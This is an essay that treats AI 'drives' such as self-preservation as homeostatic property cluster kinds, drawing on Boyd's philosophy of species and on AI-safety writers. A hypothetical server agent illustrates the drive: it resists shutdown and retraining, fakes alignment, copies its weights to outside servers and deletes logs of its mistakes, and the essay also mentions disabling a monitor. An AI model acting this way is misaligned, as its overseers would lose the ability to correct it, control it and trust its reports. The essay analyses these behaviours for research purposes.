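# AI drives as homeostatic property cluster kinds: the theory and how to test it

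## Natural kinds, AI drives and three answers to what a drive is

In the philosophy of science, a homeostatic property cluster kind (HPC kind) is a category whose members tend to share a set of properties because causal processes keep those properties together, although no single property is required for membership. The philosopher Richard Boyd developed the idea, with biological species as his main example. In AI safety research, a "drive" is a recurring tendency of an AI system toward an end such as staying in operation. It is unsettled what such a tendency consists of. One thing inside the system might produce it, the word might be a loose label for unrelated behaviours, or a drive might be an HPC kind, a real cluster with several causes.

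### What makes a kind natural

Sodium salts turn a flame yellow, to use Boyd's example. A chemist who has seen table salt and baking soda do this can expect the same of a sodium salt she has never burned, because every sodium salt contains sodium, and hot sodium atoms give off the same yellow light whatever else is in the compound. Philosophers call a category projectable if we can reliably infer from its observed members to unobserved ones. A natural kind is a category whose members share enough, for causal reasons, to support such inferences.

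White powders are not a useful grouping for a chemist. Table salt and potassium chloride are both white, but table salt gives a yellow flame and potassium chloride a lilac one. Whiteness is a real property, but the things that have it share little else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) gives a more extreme example, a group made up of Trajan's Column, the number two and Julius Caesar. It also gives an intermediate one, cars manufactured in Germany. People have uses for that grouping, so it is not arbitrary, but it reflects human interests more than any division in nature.

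The name "jade" covers two distinct minerals that look alike, so a finding about one piece of jade may not hold for the next. The name of an AI drive could likewise cover different things that look alike.

A natural kind can include things made by people. Vitamin C from a factory belongs to the same kind as vitamin C from an orange. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers disagree about chemical kinds that exist only because people make them, and every AI system also exists only because people made it. But kinds are useful because findings carry over from case to case for causal reasons, and that does not obviously depend on who or what made the cases.

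On the traditional view, each natural kind has an essence, which is a property or set of properties necessary and sufficient for belonging to it. The essence of gold is having atomic number 79. Anything with that atomic number is gold, and a metal without it is not, however yellow and heavy it is. Such essences also give kinds sharp borders. No atom lies between chlorine and argon, because chlorine has 17 protons, argon has 18, and a nucleus can't have a fraction of a proton.

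Species don't fit this view well. In *When Traditional Essentialism Fails*, Wilson, Barker and Brigandt (2007) report a near consensus among philosophers of biology that species have no essences in the traditional sense, and they agree. Yet what a zoologist learns about some ducks usually holds for other ducks, as one would expect of a natural kind. Boyd answered that causal mechanisms can make a species' properties occur together reliably enough to support such inferences, even without an essence.

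### Where the idea of AI drives comes from

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro popularised the term "AI drives" in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include self-modelling, self-improvement, protecting one's goals from modification, protecting oneself from harm, and acquiring resources.

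His usual illustration is a chess robot. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot's only goal is to win games. It expects to win 100 more if it stays on and none if its owner switches it off, and resisting the owner would use up time worth five games. Resistance then leads to 95 expected wins and compliance to none, so a robot that picks the action with the most expected wins will resist, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. It will comply instead if the designers attach a large enough penalty to resistance, which is one thing "explicitly counteracted" could mean, or if the goal is as likely to succeed without the robot as with it.

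The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general idea as the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One such aim is self-preservation, because an agent that continues to exist can often do more to achieve its goal. Another is preserving its present goals, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity, because an agent that keeps those goals is more likely to continue pursuing them.

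He attached conditions to both. An agent might change its own goals to win the trust of potential partners, for example. And software that can easily make exact duplicates of itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy, so he thought the continuity of goals was more basic than survival for such agents. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow has since used decision theory to examine which choices instrumental rationality favours when an agent's desires are picked at random. Gallow finds a bias toward preserving one's desires, as Bostrom conjectured, and another toward choices that leave less to chance. This gives the thesis some formal support, but only as a claim about biases in the choices of an agent already assumed to be rational.

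Bostrom also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug that willpower sometimes resists. He pointed out that nobody would say a typical person has a drive to fill out tax returns, even though filing them helps with nearly everything else the person wants. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later paper on Omohundro's website, still compares these tendencies to human and animal drives, but only in the sense that a system acts on them unless something explicitly contradicts them. "Drive" has only that meaning here and doesn't imply feeling.

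### From having a reason to having a tendency

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced the argument to a conditional: if your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play any once somebody turns you off, then you *should* try to prevent that. This is a claim about what an agent with a certain goal has reason to do, not about whether training has given a particular neural network a tendency to do it.

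In a conference talk later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro argued that inconsistent preferences make an agent exploitable. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. In his view, a system able to rewrite itself would look for such weaknesses and remove them, and would end up close to an ideal economic agent with an explicit statement of its goals. He thought this would happen whether the system began as a neural network or a theorem prover.

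That route depends on self-modification, but a present-day language model gets most of its tendencies from a training process that other agents set up. In such a model, a reason to survive becomes a tendency only if three further conditions hold, any of which could fail: the model pursues some goal that extends past the moment of shutdown, it registers that shutdown would interfere with that goal, and this affects what it does.

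A model could also show a tendency toward self-preservation without having an instrumental reason for it. A model that has learned to imitate human writing may plead against shutdown because machines in stories do, without having any goal that the plea would serve. The instrumental argument is therefore a reason to look for self-preservation in trained models, but it does not show that anyone will find it or what it would consist of.

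### What happens inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and calculates, for each possible next piece of text, how likely it is to follow. The calculation depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, the model's weights. Training means changing the weights, and it usually goes in stages:

- In pretraining, developers have the network predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. An algorithm nudges the weights after each batch so that the predictions improve. Most of what the model can imitate or recall comes from here, including whatever people have written about robots and their off switches.
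- Fine-tuning is further training of the model on a smaller set of examples, such as well-written answers to users' questions.
- In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts at a task and a person, a program or another model scores them. The algorithm then changes the weights so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, but the prompt changes from one use to the next. The prompt is all the text the model receives on that occasion, which can include the operator's instructions, a user's question or the contents of an inbox. As the network processes a prompt, it computes long series of intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers can record these numbers and alter them partway through the computation, which makes activations a natural place to look for a state that might correspond to a drive.

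A model's tendency can depend on its weights, the prompt, or both. If a model objects to shutdown only when instructed to finish a job no matter what, the instructions are part of the explanation.

### Self-preservation, with three accounts of it

Imagine that a company runs a language model as an agent. The model can read email, run commands and edit files, and its job is to look after the company's servers. One morning the inbox contains a message announcing that a newer model will take over on Friday. Four things the agent might do, in this situation or one like it, would lead most observers to speak of a drive toward self-preservation:

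- It objects to shutdown, by writing to the manager with arguments for cancelling the replacement.
- It copies itself, by moving a file of its own weights to a server outside the company's control.
- It resists changes to its goals. The company begins retraining it for other work, and during the retraining it gives the answers the trainers are looking for, so that its existing aims survive.
- It hides conduct that would get it replaced, by deleting the log entry that records a serious mistake.

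The case is invented and the four behaviours serve only as a fixed example. The accounts below differ over what would connect them.

On the **common-cause account**, one internal state or variable produces all four behaviours. It could be a pattern of activations that represents the agent's own continued operation as something to secure, and it would explain the behaviours roughly as atomic number explains the properties of gold. Omohundro's ideal agent fits this account, since all its drives follow from one explicit set of goals. The state must be specific for the account to have any content. All of a model's behaviour depends on its weights, so citing the weights as the common cause would make every pair of behaviours count as one drive. If a specific state is the cause, suppressing it should weaken all four behaviours.

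The account does not imply that all four appear every time, and Bostrom's remark about duplicates helps explain why. An agent that cares only about its goal, and has already put a copy of itself somewhere safe, may have no reason to argue with the manager about Friday. One cause can produce copying in one situation and objections in another, so a researcher who only counted how often the two appear in the same conversation could miss the connection.

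The **behavioural-list account** denies that there is any such connection. Each behaviour has its own cause, and "self-preservation" is a name that observers give to the collection. The agent might object because its instructions gave it a project due on Monday, and copy the file because it learned the habit of making backups from system administrators. It might resist retraining because earlier fine-tuning taught it to hold its values steady under pressure, and delete the log entry because reinforcement learning rewarded tidy logs. Self-preservation would then be like jade, and a model's objection to shutdown would be no evidence of whether it hides its mistakes.

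Shard theory is an informal view similar to this one. The online essay *Contra “Strong Coherence”* credits it to Quintin Pope and a writer who uses the name TurnTrout. *Is Strong Coherence Anti-Natural?* summarises it as the view that a learning system's values are rules of thumb left by past reinforcement, each of which becomes more active in contexts like those where it was first reinforced. The essay contrasts this with a system that always picks whatever maximises one fixed measure of value. Shard theory is not quite the same as the behavioural-list account, because a single learned rule of thumb could cover two or three of the four behaviours, and several rules could operate in the same context.

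*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a more general doubt by concluding that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If so, "it copied the file in order to survive" may always be partly the observer's interpretation. This seems to make it hard to decide which acts of copying belong in the example. It matters less once those acts are chosen, because researchers can check whether the file moved and whether the log entry disappeared, and they can study whether such acts occur together without first agreeing on their purpose.

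The third possibility is the **several-mechanism cluster**, which applies Boyd's idea to a drive: several mechanisms hold the four behaviours together, and no single one is essential. Pretraining might link all four, since many stories feature a machine that pleads, escapes, deceives and refuses to change. Reinforcement learning on long tasks might strengthen whatever keeps the agent working when something threatens to interrupt it, which could include both objecting and hiding errors. Instructions that stress the importance of the job might make several of the behaviours more likely at once. If developers removed the stories from the training data, the behaviours would occur together less reliably, but on this account much of the cluster would remain.

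The behavioural-list and cluster accounts both involve several causes, but they differ in how the causes connect to the behaviours. On the list account each cause produces its own behaviour, whereas in a cluster the causes overlap. Because of this overlap, a model that shows two of the behaviours is more likely to show the others, and a researcher can make that inference about a model she has not yet tested. A cluster may even have one main mechanism. It would be a common-cause case if researchers found that all four behaviours depend on that mechanism and fade without it.

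### Two meanings of "homeostasis"

The word "homeostatic" can be misread here because psychologists who study drives use it in a different sense. In drive theory, an older account of animal motivation, homeostasis is the regulation of a bodily variable. For example, when an animal loses water, it gets thirstier and drinks, which returns its water level to the normal range.

Boyd's homeostasis concerns properties that stay together across the members of a kind. They stay together because mechanisms make departures from the usual combination unlikely to last, or because some of the properties favour the presence of others. No individual member has to monitor or correct anything. If each new generation of models learned from much the same documents and training tasks, the four behaviours might keep occurring together even with no regulating device in any of the models. Boyd called the causal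 processes that keep a cluster's properties together "homeostatic mechanisms", but "stabilizing mechanisms" is a less confusing name.

The two meanings are especially easy to confuse in the case of self-preservation, because the phrase suggests a system that regulates its own operation as a body regulates its water. A model could do this and show only one of the four behaviours, for example by restarting itself whenever it crashes. It is also possible for a model to show all four without containing anything that tracks whether it is running.

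## Boyd's account of kinds as property clusters, with species as the example

Boyd first proposed homeostatic property clusters to explain categories that philosophers study, such as rationality, reference and moral goodness. But the philosopher P. D. Magnus points out that Boyd's clearest example was biological species. Species support inferences much as sodium salts do, but the members of a species share no single ingredient comparable to sodium.

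### Why species have no traditional essence

Wilson and colleagues contrast tigers with electrons. A physicist who has studied one electron knows what the others are like, but tigers differ in ways that biologists can't ignore. Some tigers have better camouflage or are more likely to survive a disease, and natural selection acts on differences like these.

Traditional essentialists regarded such variation as a departure from a natural state, which every organism would reach if nothing interfered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on species credits Elliott Sober (1980) with the objection that evolutionary explanations have replaced this essentialist one. Biologists now treat variation as normal in a population and as one of the causes of how the population later changes.

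No single trait defines tigers as a species. A tiger born without stripes is still a tiger, and members of different species can be alike in both appearance and genes, as *Species, Variability, and Integration* notes. Even a trait that every living tiger has would not define the species, because, as Brigandt (2009) notes in *Natural kinds in evolution and systematics*, other members of the species may evolve different features.

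The borders of species are also blurred. David Hull, another philosopher of biology, argued in 1965 that traditional essences require strict borders, whereas one species usually splits into two too gradually for any dividing line to be principled. Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, adds, following Darwin, that better knowledge would not remove the blur. A new species arises through populations intermediate between it and its parent species, so evolutionary theory implies that some organisms will not clearly belong to either.

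Wilson and colleagues think variation, more than change over time or vague borders, is the fundamental problem. They seem right, because although an essence could perhaps have fuzzy edges, a traditional essence must at least be present in every member and produce the kind's typical traits. If the members of a species differ by nature, nothing meets that requirement.

### From essences to clusters

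Anyone who knows that a lump of metal is gold can predict its density, its melting point and how well it conducts electricity. Boyd observed that natural kinds are useful because of such large families of correlated properties, even when philosophers define a kind by only one or two of them. He asked whether the whole family could define some kinds, and whether it could still do so if the correlations were imperfect, so that most members had most of the properties.

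Ludwig Wittgenstein had already described words that work somewhat like this. His best-known example is "game". Chess, football and patience resemble one another in overlapping ways, but no common feature makes them all games. Boyd's proposal differs in that causal processes unite the cluster. Webbed feet and water-repellent feathers go together in ducks because of processes that would operate even if nobody had a word for ducks. On the behavioural-list account, "self-preservation" would be more like "game" than like a kind in Boyd's sense.

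Wilson and colleagues show how far the account departs from a checklist of required properties. Suppose a kind has a cluster of ten properties, labelled *a* to *j*. One individual has *a*, *c*, *e* and *g*, and another has *b*, *d*, *f* and *h*. Both might belong to the kind, though they share no property. A third individual, with *g*, *h*, *i* and *j*, might not belong even though it shares a property with each of the others.

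To settle such cases, biologists have to find out which processes produced the properties and how the properties depend on one another. Counting properties isn't enough. A caterpillar and a butterfly look less alike than two butterflies of different species, but the caterpillar and the butterfly can be stages of one animal's development.

### Boyd's eleven conditions

Boyd stated the account in full in *Homeostasis, Species, and Higher Taxa* (1999), listing eleven conditions. Condition 1 is that a family of properties occurs together in an important number of cases, as a matter of fact and not of logic. For example, mallards have webbed feet, water-repellent feathers and broad, flat bills, although a bird could logically have just one of these.

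Condition 2 concerns homeostasis, or what keeps the properties together. According to Boyd, some of the properties may favour the presence of others, underlying mechanisms may maintain the family as a whole, or both may happen at once.

Beavers illustrate how properties can favour one another. Their dams create ponds, where webbed hind feet are an advantage. Dam-building therefore helps keep webbed feet in the species, and webbed feet make it easier to work on dams. Properties can also occur together because of an underlying mechanism, such as inheritance. A duckling inherits both webbed feet and a flat bill from its parents, but neither trait produces the other.

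The agent that looks after a company's servers could have a cluster of either sort. If it resists retraining, it also protects its other habits, including any habit of copying itself, that retraining might have removed. If it hides its misconduct, the developers won't notice it and so won't correct it. These behaviours would then help to preserve one another even if they began separately. Stories about machines in the pretraining data would be an underlying mechanism, because they could teach a model all four behaviours at once. If a researcher looked for one internal state behind the four behaviours and found none, that would be evidence against the common-cause account but wouldn't rule out the cluster account.

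Condition 3 requires the cluster to be causally important, meaning that many of its properties act together with the mechanisms to produce effects that matter to theory or practice. A mallard's feet, feathers and bill together let it live and feed on a pond, which none of them would do alone. This condition excludes correlated properties that have no important effects together.

Under three of the conditions, researchers have to discover the definition of a kind. People apply a word to things that have most of the properties (condition 4), but unlike the meaning of "bachelor", the meaning of the word doesn't settle what belongs to the kind. The definition consists of all or part of the cluster, along with some or all of the mechanisms, and scientists have to find out which properties and mechanisms to include (condition 5). They also have to find out how much each one counts in a doubtful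 case (condition 7). For example, naturalists once grouped whales with fish because of their shape and habitat, but reclassified them after learning that lungs, milk and ancestry were better guides to the rest of a whale's biology.

Doubtful cases arise because homeostasis can be imperfect. Under condition 6, a thing may have only some of the properties, or only some of the mechanisms may affect it. A sterile mallard can't breed with other mallards, but biologists would still classify it as a mallard without hesitation because it has mallard parents and a mallard's anatomy.

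Other cases have no answer (condition 8). Suppose a river changes course and divides a population of mice. After a thousand years, mice from the two banks can still breed with each other, but after a million years they can't. At some point in between, only a few pairings produce fertile young, and even someone who knew every fact about the mice could not say whether they were one species or two. A committee could rule that there are two species once fewer than 5 per cent of pairings succeed, but condition 10 implies that this would make the category worse, because nothing important in the biology changes at 5 per cent. If AI drives are kinds of this sort, some models will neither clearly have a drive toward self-preservation nor clearly lack one, and a stricter definition would only hide this.

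Condition 11 gives the cluster a historical identity, so it can remain the same cluster while its properties and mechanisms change over time. For example, in the industrial parts of nineteenth-century England, peppered moths went from mostly pale to mostly dark without becoming a new species. Some critics have objected that a homeostatic kind could not evolve. Wilson and colleagues reply that interbreeding, one of the processes that keep a species together, also spreads new traits between populations, so the species can change as a unit.

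The same condition could apply to drives. A chatbot can only plead against shutdown, whereas a later model that can run commands might copy itself, and both behaviours could show the same drive at different stages. Without some restriction, a defender of the drive could call any new behaviour its latest form. Boyd requires the changes to preserve an identity that matters for explanation and inference, so what researchers learned about the earlier behaviour would have to help them predict the later one.

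### The accommodation thesis

The remaining condition, number 9, is that the cluster and its mechanisms matter enough causally for the category to be a natural kind. According to Boyd's accommodation thesis, a kind is natural because using the category fits, or accommodates, our inferences to the causal structure of the world. Naturalness is therefore a relation between a category, the inferences people make with it, and the causes that make those inferences succeed or fail.

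Boyd had laid the basis for this in 1991, using a problem from John Locke. Locke held that nature makes things alike or different, but that people draw the borders between kinds. If those borders were arbitrary, chemists would have no reason to expect the next sample of a substance to have the same inner make-up as the last, or to behave the same way. Yet chemists do predict such things, and in Boyd's view they can because they have adjusted their categories to fit causes. They judge which categories are projectable, or fit for such predictions, using theories that may need revision, so their definitions must be open to revision too.

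How much a category's definition should depend on facts about the world, rather than on convention, varies with the category's use. Biologists use genes to explain things, so the definition of "gene" should contain few conventions, whereas the definition of "fish fork" can be almost wholly conventional. Boyd's example of a mixed case is being legally married in New York State. The legal definition includes consent, which matters in explaining what people do, but it also includes largely arbitrary rules about who counts as a member of the clergy.

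Whether a kind is natural also depends on the inquiry. Ecologists generalise about predators, a category that includes spiders, pike and lions, but an anatomist would learn little from grouping these animals together. Investigators still can't group things however they like, because once ecologists ask how predators affect the number of prey, facts about the animals determine whether the category gives reliable answers. In the same way, "self-preservation" might be a good category for predicting what AI agents will do but a poor one for describing the computations inside them.

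### The mechanisms that hold a species together

Boyd and his defenders name several different homeostatic mechanisms for species, of which interbreeding has received the most attention. Wilson and colleagues describe two of its effects. It spreads useful new genes, so a mutation that protects against a disease in the north of a species' range can reach the south after enough generations. It also helps to suppress genes that work badly with the common ones, because animals that carry them leave fewer descendants. Ruth Millikan refers to this second effect in her *Reply to Boyd on Historical Kinds and the Special Sciences* (2014), where she traces the homeostasis of a gene pool to the strict requirements that any new gene entering it must meet.

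Genetic similarity in turn helps to keep interbreeding possible, because genes affect how animals court and whether their young survive. Both parts of condition 2 apply here, since interbreeding and similar genes favour each other and each supports many further traits.

Common descent can make populations alike even when they exchange no genes. Two populations that have lived on separate islands for centuries, for example, still resemble each other because they inherited their traits from the same founders. Selection can also keep them alike if they occupy similar niches, since the same predators and food will favour the same traits.

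Shared development limits the variation that can arise, because embryos that grow in much the same way can differ in only so many respects. These limits often extend well beyond one species. Giraffes and mice, for example, both have seven neck bones.

Sometimes one of these mechanisms is missing. Several species of whiptail lizard in North America consist entirely of females, which reproduce without mating, so interbreeding can't keep the members of each species similar. But each daughter inherits her mother's genes, grows up in the same way and lives in the same habitat, so what a zoologist learns about some of these lizards still applies to others. Without mating, however, a useful mutation can't spread from one family line to another.

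The several-mechanism cluster implies this pattern for drives, but asexual species are only indirect evidence for it. Nobody took interbreeding away from a species and watched what happened, and the asexual species available for study are those that survived.

Wilson and colleagues also treat the category *species* as a cluster. Most species have interbreeding members, a common ancestry, a shared niche and other such features, but asexual species lack the first and are still species. The philosopher Marc Ereshefsky instead proposed giving up the word "species" and using three categories, one each for interbreeding, descent and ecology. Wilson and colleagues answer that a species usually has several of these features and that the features are causally linked. Similarly, if objecting to shutdown and copying oneself turned out to have unconnected causes in most models, it would be better to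 split the category of self-preservation.

Some of what belongs to a cluster can also lie outside the individual. Wilson and colleagues discuss stem cells, which can renew themselves for a long time and develop into several other types of cell. Three studies each listed genes that are especially active in stem cells, and only one gene appeared on all three lists. Whether a cell remains a stem cell depends partly on the chemicals and cells around it. A language model's tendencies can similarly depend on its prompt, and this alone would not stop a drive from being a real kind.

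The account also has to allow for regular differences within a kind, such as those between males and females. Ereshefsky and Mohan Matthen objected in 2005 that it can't, because it focuses on what members share. Wilson and colleagues reply that members can share conditional properties, such as "if male, it has testes", which is true of every dog, including the females. This reply is reasonable if independent evidence supports the conditions. For an AI agent, the property might be "if it has no copy elsewhere, it objects to replacement". A researcher would have to check that having a copy affects whether the agent objects, since with enough invented conditions any set of behaviours could pass for a cluster.

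### Essences of a new sort

In the 1999 paper, Boyd said that species have real essences, though not of the traditional sort. The essence of a species is its property cluster together with the mechanisms that maintain it. No single property in it has to be present in every member, much of it consists of relations such as ancestry, and it can change over time. Wilson and colleagues likewise describe the clusters as essences "in a softened sense". People often summarise Boyd as saying that species are natural kinds without essences, which is accurate only if "essence" has its traditional sense.

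Boyd counted mechanisms as part of what defines a kind. Wilson and colleagues usually define a kind by its "causally basic" properties, meaning those that explain many of its other properties, and they leave open whether the mechanisms that bring these together belong in the definition. This difference matters for drives. Suppose two AI models show the same four self-preserving behaviours, one because of stories in its pretraining data and the other because of reinforcement learning. The models may have two different drives if the mechanisms are part of the definition, or one drive with two origins if they aren't.

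Wilson and colleagues also distinguish basic properties from surface properties, which help people recognise a kind but depend on more basic ones. A birdwatcher identifies a mallard by its green head, and its ancestry and genes explain why the green head occurs together with its other traits. The four behaviours could be surface properties. They would still be useful for detecting a drive, but a good definition of the drive would mention whatever they depend on.

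### Are species individuals?

The biologist Michael Ghiselin, in 1974, and David Hull, in 1978, responded differently to the failure of traditional essences. They argued that a species is a single individual rather than a kind. It extends over space and time, and each organism is a part of it, as a cell is part of a body. This view accounts easily for evolution, since an individual can change a great deal and remain the same individual. It also explains why descent matters so much. Birds exactly like mallards that evolved on another planet would not be mallards, even though gold found there would still be gold.

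Wilson and colleagues have two main objections. First, the organisms in a species are scattered and most never interact, whereas the parts of an animal are next to each other and work together. The organisms may respond to similar pressures in similar ways, but so could things that are not parts of one whole. Second, the proposal does not help with the many other biological categories that lack traditional essences, such as predators, which no one would say make up a single individual.

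Boyd's answer in 1999 was more conciliatory. He thought the distinction between natural kinds and natural individuals was almost merely pragmatic. Biologists must also fit their concepts to causal structure to say when an animal begins, what belongs to it and which changes it can survive, so accommodation applies to individuals as well as kinds. And since a kind already has a history under condition 11, a species can depend on its ancestry and still be a kind.

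The account of drives doesn't depend on whether species are kinds or individuals. A drive that appeared in models from several companies would be more like *predator* than like *mallard*, because its members need not descend from one another. Even if species were individuals, property clusters could still be the right account of categories like that.

### Hacking's reply and the kinds that people make

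Boyd wrote his 1991 paper in response to *A Tradition of Natural Kinds*, in which the philosopher Ian Hacking identified a long-standing tradition of thinking about which categories support reliable generalisations. Hacking replied in the same issue with *On Boyd* (1991). He welcomed the clusters and called the theory "the best recent contribution to the doctrine of natural kinds". He thought the tradition began around 1800, too late to include Locke, and that earlier writers in it, such as John Stuart Mill, had never cared about necessary and sufficient conditions anyway. He also insisted on distinguishing Boyd's clusters from Wittgenstein's family resemblances, because Wittgenstein had meant to contrast words like "game" with the names of species.

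They disagreed about human kinds, the categories people use to classify people, such as multiple personality and child abuse, which Hacking had studied. He argued that these classifications "loop back" and change the people they describe. People who learn that they fall under a description may come to think and act differently, and others then revise the description to fit them. Electrons don't change in response to what physicists call them. Hacking saw no reason to make human kinds fit the model of natural kinds, and thought that induction and explanation had little to do with the role human kinds play in our lives.

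Boyd accepted that classification can change what it classifies, but only through ordinary causes, such as people reading a diagnosis and acting on it, and never just because a theorist has adopted a definition. If so, social categories can still support induction. His example was generalisations about how unemployment affects wages, which he thought hold despite any effect the word "unemployment" has on workers. Hacking doubted that Boyd's phrase "ordinary causal mechanisms" meant anything, and he also thought it left out the interesting part, which is how particular classifications and people act on each other.

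AI drives fall somewhere between electrons and human kinds. Language models learn from what people write, including descriptions of AI systems that try to survive. If such a description enters a later model's pretraining data, it could make that model more likely to behave as described. Boyd could accept this as one more causal process, and even as a stabilizing mechanism, since the same description could promote several of the behaviours together. But Hacking's point would still apply, because researchers who published an account of the drive might change the next generation of models they meant to study.

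## Objections to the account and how each changes what counts as a kind

A drive with a single cause could still be a homeostatic property cluster kind, because one underlying mechanism is enough to meet Boyd's condition 2, on what keeps the properties together. Anyone who wants the cluster account to be a middle position between one hidden cause and a loose list of behaviours therefore needs a narrower statement of it than Boyd gave. Critics of his theory have raised problems that affect how to word that statement.

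### When one mechanism is enough

Many philosophers have read Boyd as saying that each kind has exactly one mechanism. Magnus (2014), in *NK≠HPC*, cites Paul Griffiths, who gave the mechanism the role of the traditional essence and counted the chemical elements, with their shared microstructure, among these kinds. Boyd's wording is broader, as de Canson acknowledges in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* before adopting the narrow reading. But the broad wording still covers the one-mechanism case. If a single pattern of activations made the server agent object to shutdown, copy itself, resist retraining and hide its mistakes, the common-cause account would be true, and the drive could also meet all of Boyd's conditions.

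The several-mechanism cluster is the narrower claim. A drive is a cluster of this sort if:

- a model that shows some of the behaviours is more likely to show the others;
- at least two mechanisms contribute to this, and each of them connects two or more of the behaviours;
- the loss of any one mechanism would leave much of the connection in place.

In a hypothetical example, 60 per cent of models that object to shutdown also hide their mistakes, compared with 20 per cent of models that don't object. The 40-point difference roughly measures how closely the two behaviours go together. When developers train new models without stories about machines that fight to survive, the difference falls to 30 points. When they keep the stories but change the reinforcement learning, it falls to 25, and when they make both changes, it falls to 5. Both mechanisms matter, but neither is indispensable. If removing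 the stories alone had cut the difference to 5, the stories would have been indispensable and the drive would not have been a cluster maintained by several mechanisms.

This definition excludes some kinds that Boyd would accept, namely any drive that has one indispensable mechanism or needs several at once. For example, a model might learn the four behaviours from stories but show them only after reinforcement learning on long tasks. Removing either the stories or the reinforcement learning would then end the cluster. The definition is also vague about how much of the connection has to survive. Researchers can choose a threshold before an experiment, but a drive just below it won't differ much from one just above.

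### Whether stability is enough

In *Natural Kindness*, Slater (2014) leaves mechanisms out of the definition of a kind, arguing that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for the stable clustering that makes a category useful.

His argument against sufficiency uses a thermostat that keeps a guest room comfortable only while it has power. If the wiring is unreliable, guests may still be cold. The owner could build a robot to switch the thermostat back on, but would then need to know how reliable the robot is. An instruction in an AI agent's prompt might similarly hold several behaviours together. A researcher who found that it did would still not know how stable the cluster is, because the operator could delete the instruction at any time.

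Slater disputes the claim that a kind needs a mechanism to keep its properties together. His example is two species of fruit fly, *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, which look so alike that biologists at first thought them physically identical. They are reproductively isolated, so interbreeding can't keep them similar. Slater thinks their shared traits persist largely because little has disturbed them. A defender of Boyd could call inheritance the mechanism, since parents pass on copies of their traits. Slater finds this ad hoc because reproduction also passes on the variation that evolution needs, so it would count as a stabilizing mechanism only when nothing overrode it.

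The meaning of "mechanism" makes a practical difference for language models, because the processes that brought a model's four behaviours together may have ended with training. If so, the behaviours persist only because nobody has changed the weights.

Slater replaces mechanisms with "cliquish stability". A cluster of properties is cliquishly stable if having some of them reliably indicates having the whole cluster, even if individuals can lose it. Similarly, if five people form a clique and you see three of them at the mall, the other two are probably there too, no matter how long they stay.

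To state this more exactly, let [φ] be the cluster and let [φ₁], [φ₂] and so on be sub-clusters, each with some but not all of its properties. For any individual *x*, and for many of the sub-clusters, the following must hold:

([φ₁]*x* ⇒ [φ]*x*) ∧ ([φ₂]*x* ⇒ [φ]*x*) ∧ …

The double arrow means "makes probable", and having the cluster means having many of its properties, not necessarily all. For the server agent, one sub-cluster could be objecting and copying, and another resisting retraining and hiding mistakes. Either pair should make the rest of the cluster likely. Slater also requires that these connections would still hold if circumstances differed in relevant ways.

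Which differences are relevant depends on the inquiry. In an example Slater borrows from the philosopher Marc Lange, anthropologists believe that people of entirely Native American heritage have blood type O or A. The explanation is that the small band that crossed from Siberia to Alaska happened not to carry the allele for type B. A different band might have carried it, but an emergency doctor can ignore that possibility. She needs the generalisation to hold however soon the patient arrives and whatever drugs the patient has taken. Similarly, a company that deploys an AI model unchanged needs the cluster that makes up a drive to persist under new prompts and tools. A company that plans to retrain the model needs the cluster to persist through retraining too, so the same cluster could be a kind for the first company's purposes but not for the second's.

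Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, object that stability alone supports too few inferences. Their example is the discovery of tiny gears that synchronise the hind legs of a young planthopper when it jumps. Biologists could reasonably expect other young planthoppers to have the gears, because such a complex structure is unlikely to be an accident and its genetic, selective or developmental cause is probably common to the species. But the gears were not among the properties already known to cluster, so the stability of that cluster gives no reason to expect them in other planthoppers. Onishi and Serpico argue that appealing to stable patterns across a wider group of insects would not solve the problem, because biologists would still not know whether the gears belonged to the known kind or marked a new one within the group.

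They also think Slater's account has trouble with things whose properties change with their conditions. Solid and molten gold have different properties, and a separate list of properties for each temperature would not explain why both are gold. Similarly, two lists of behaviours would not explain why pleading in a chat window and copying files on a server belong to one drive.

Both sides seem right about different inferences. Researchers can predict the four known behaviours from one another without knowing why they go together. But if one model also disables a monitoring program, a behaviour outside the original cluster, the cluster's stability gives researchers no reason to expect this in other models. They would have a reason if they knew that the cluster came from training that strengthens whatever keeps an agent working, and that the other models had the same training.

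### Where one mechanism ends and another begins

Once the account includes causes again, researchers have to count them, because "several mechanisms, none indispensable" means little unless they can tell one mechanism from two. In *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, Craver argues that such judgements always depend partly on convention. Onishi and Serpico divide his argument into three problems, all of which arise for the server agent.

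The boundary problem is how to decide what to include in a mechanism. If an agent objects to shutdown only when its instructions stress the importance of the job, a researcher could treat the instructions as part of the mechanism or as a condition under which the mechanism operates. The causal facts don't seem to favour either description.

Whether two models share a mechanism also depends on how abstractly we describe it. Suppose developers rewarded one model for finishing long programming tasks and another for finishing long games. The models share a mechanism if we describe it as "reward for finishing long tasks", but not if we describe it in more detail. Counting only differences that have an effect doesn't solve this problem because, as Craver argues, every detectable difference has some effect, and which effects are too small to matter depends on our interests.

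The remaining problem is that the causes that produced a thing can differ from the causes now at work in it. People contract HIV in different ways and end up with the same infection. In a language model, training on stories and reinforcement learning might both strengthen a single internal state that produces all four behaviours. The drive would then be a several-mechanism cluster if we count training processes, but a common-cause drive if we count states inside the trained model.

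This objection seems the most serious of the three for the definition of a several-mechanism cluster. To answer it, anyone who says that a drive has several mechanisms should specify whether these are processes in training or in the trained model. Researchers can then test a claim about training by removing stories from the training data, or a claim about the trained model by suppressing a pattern of activations.

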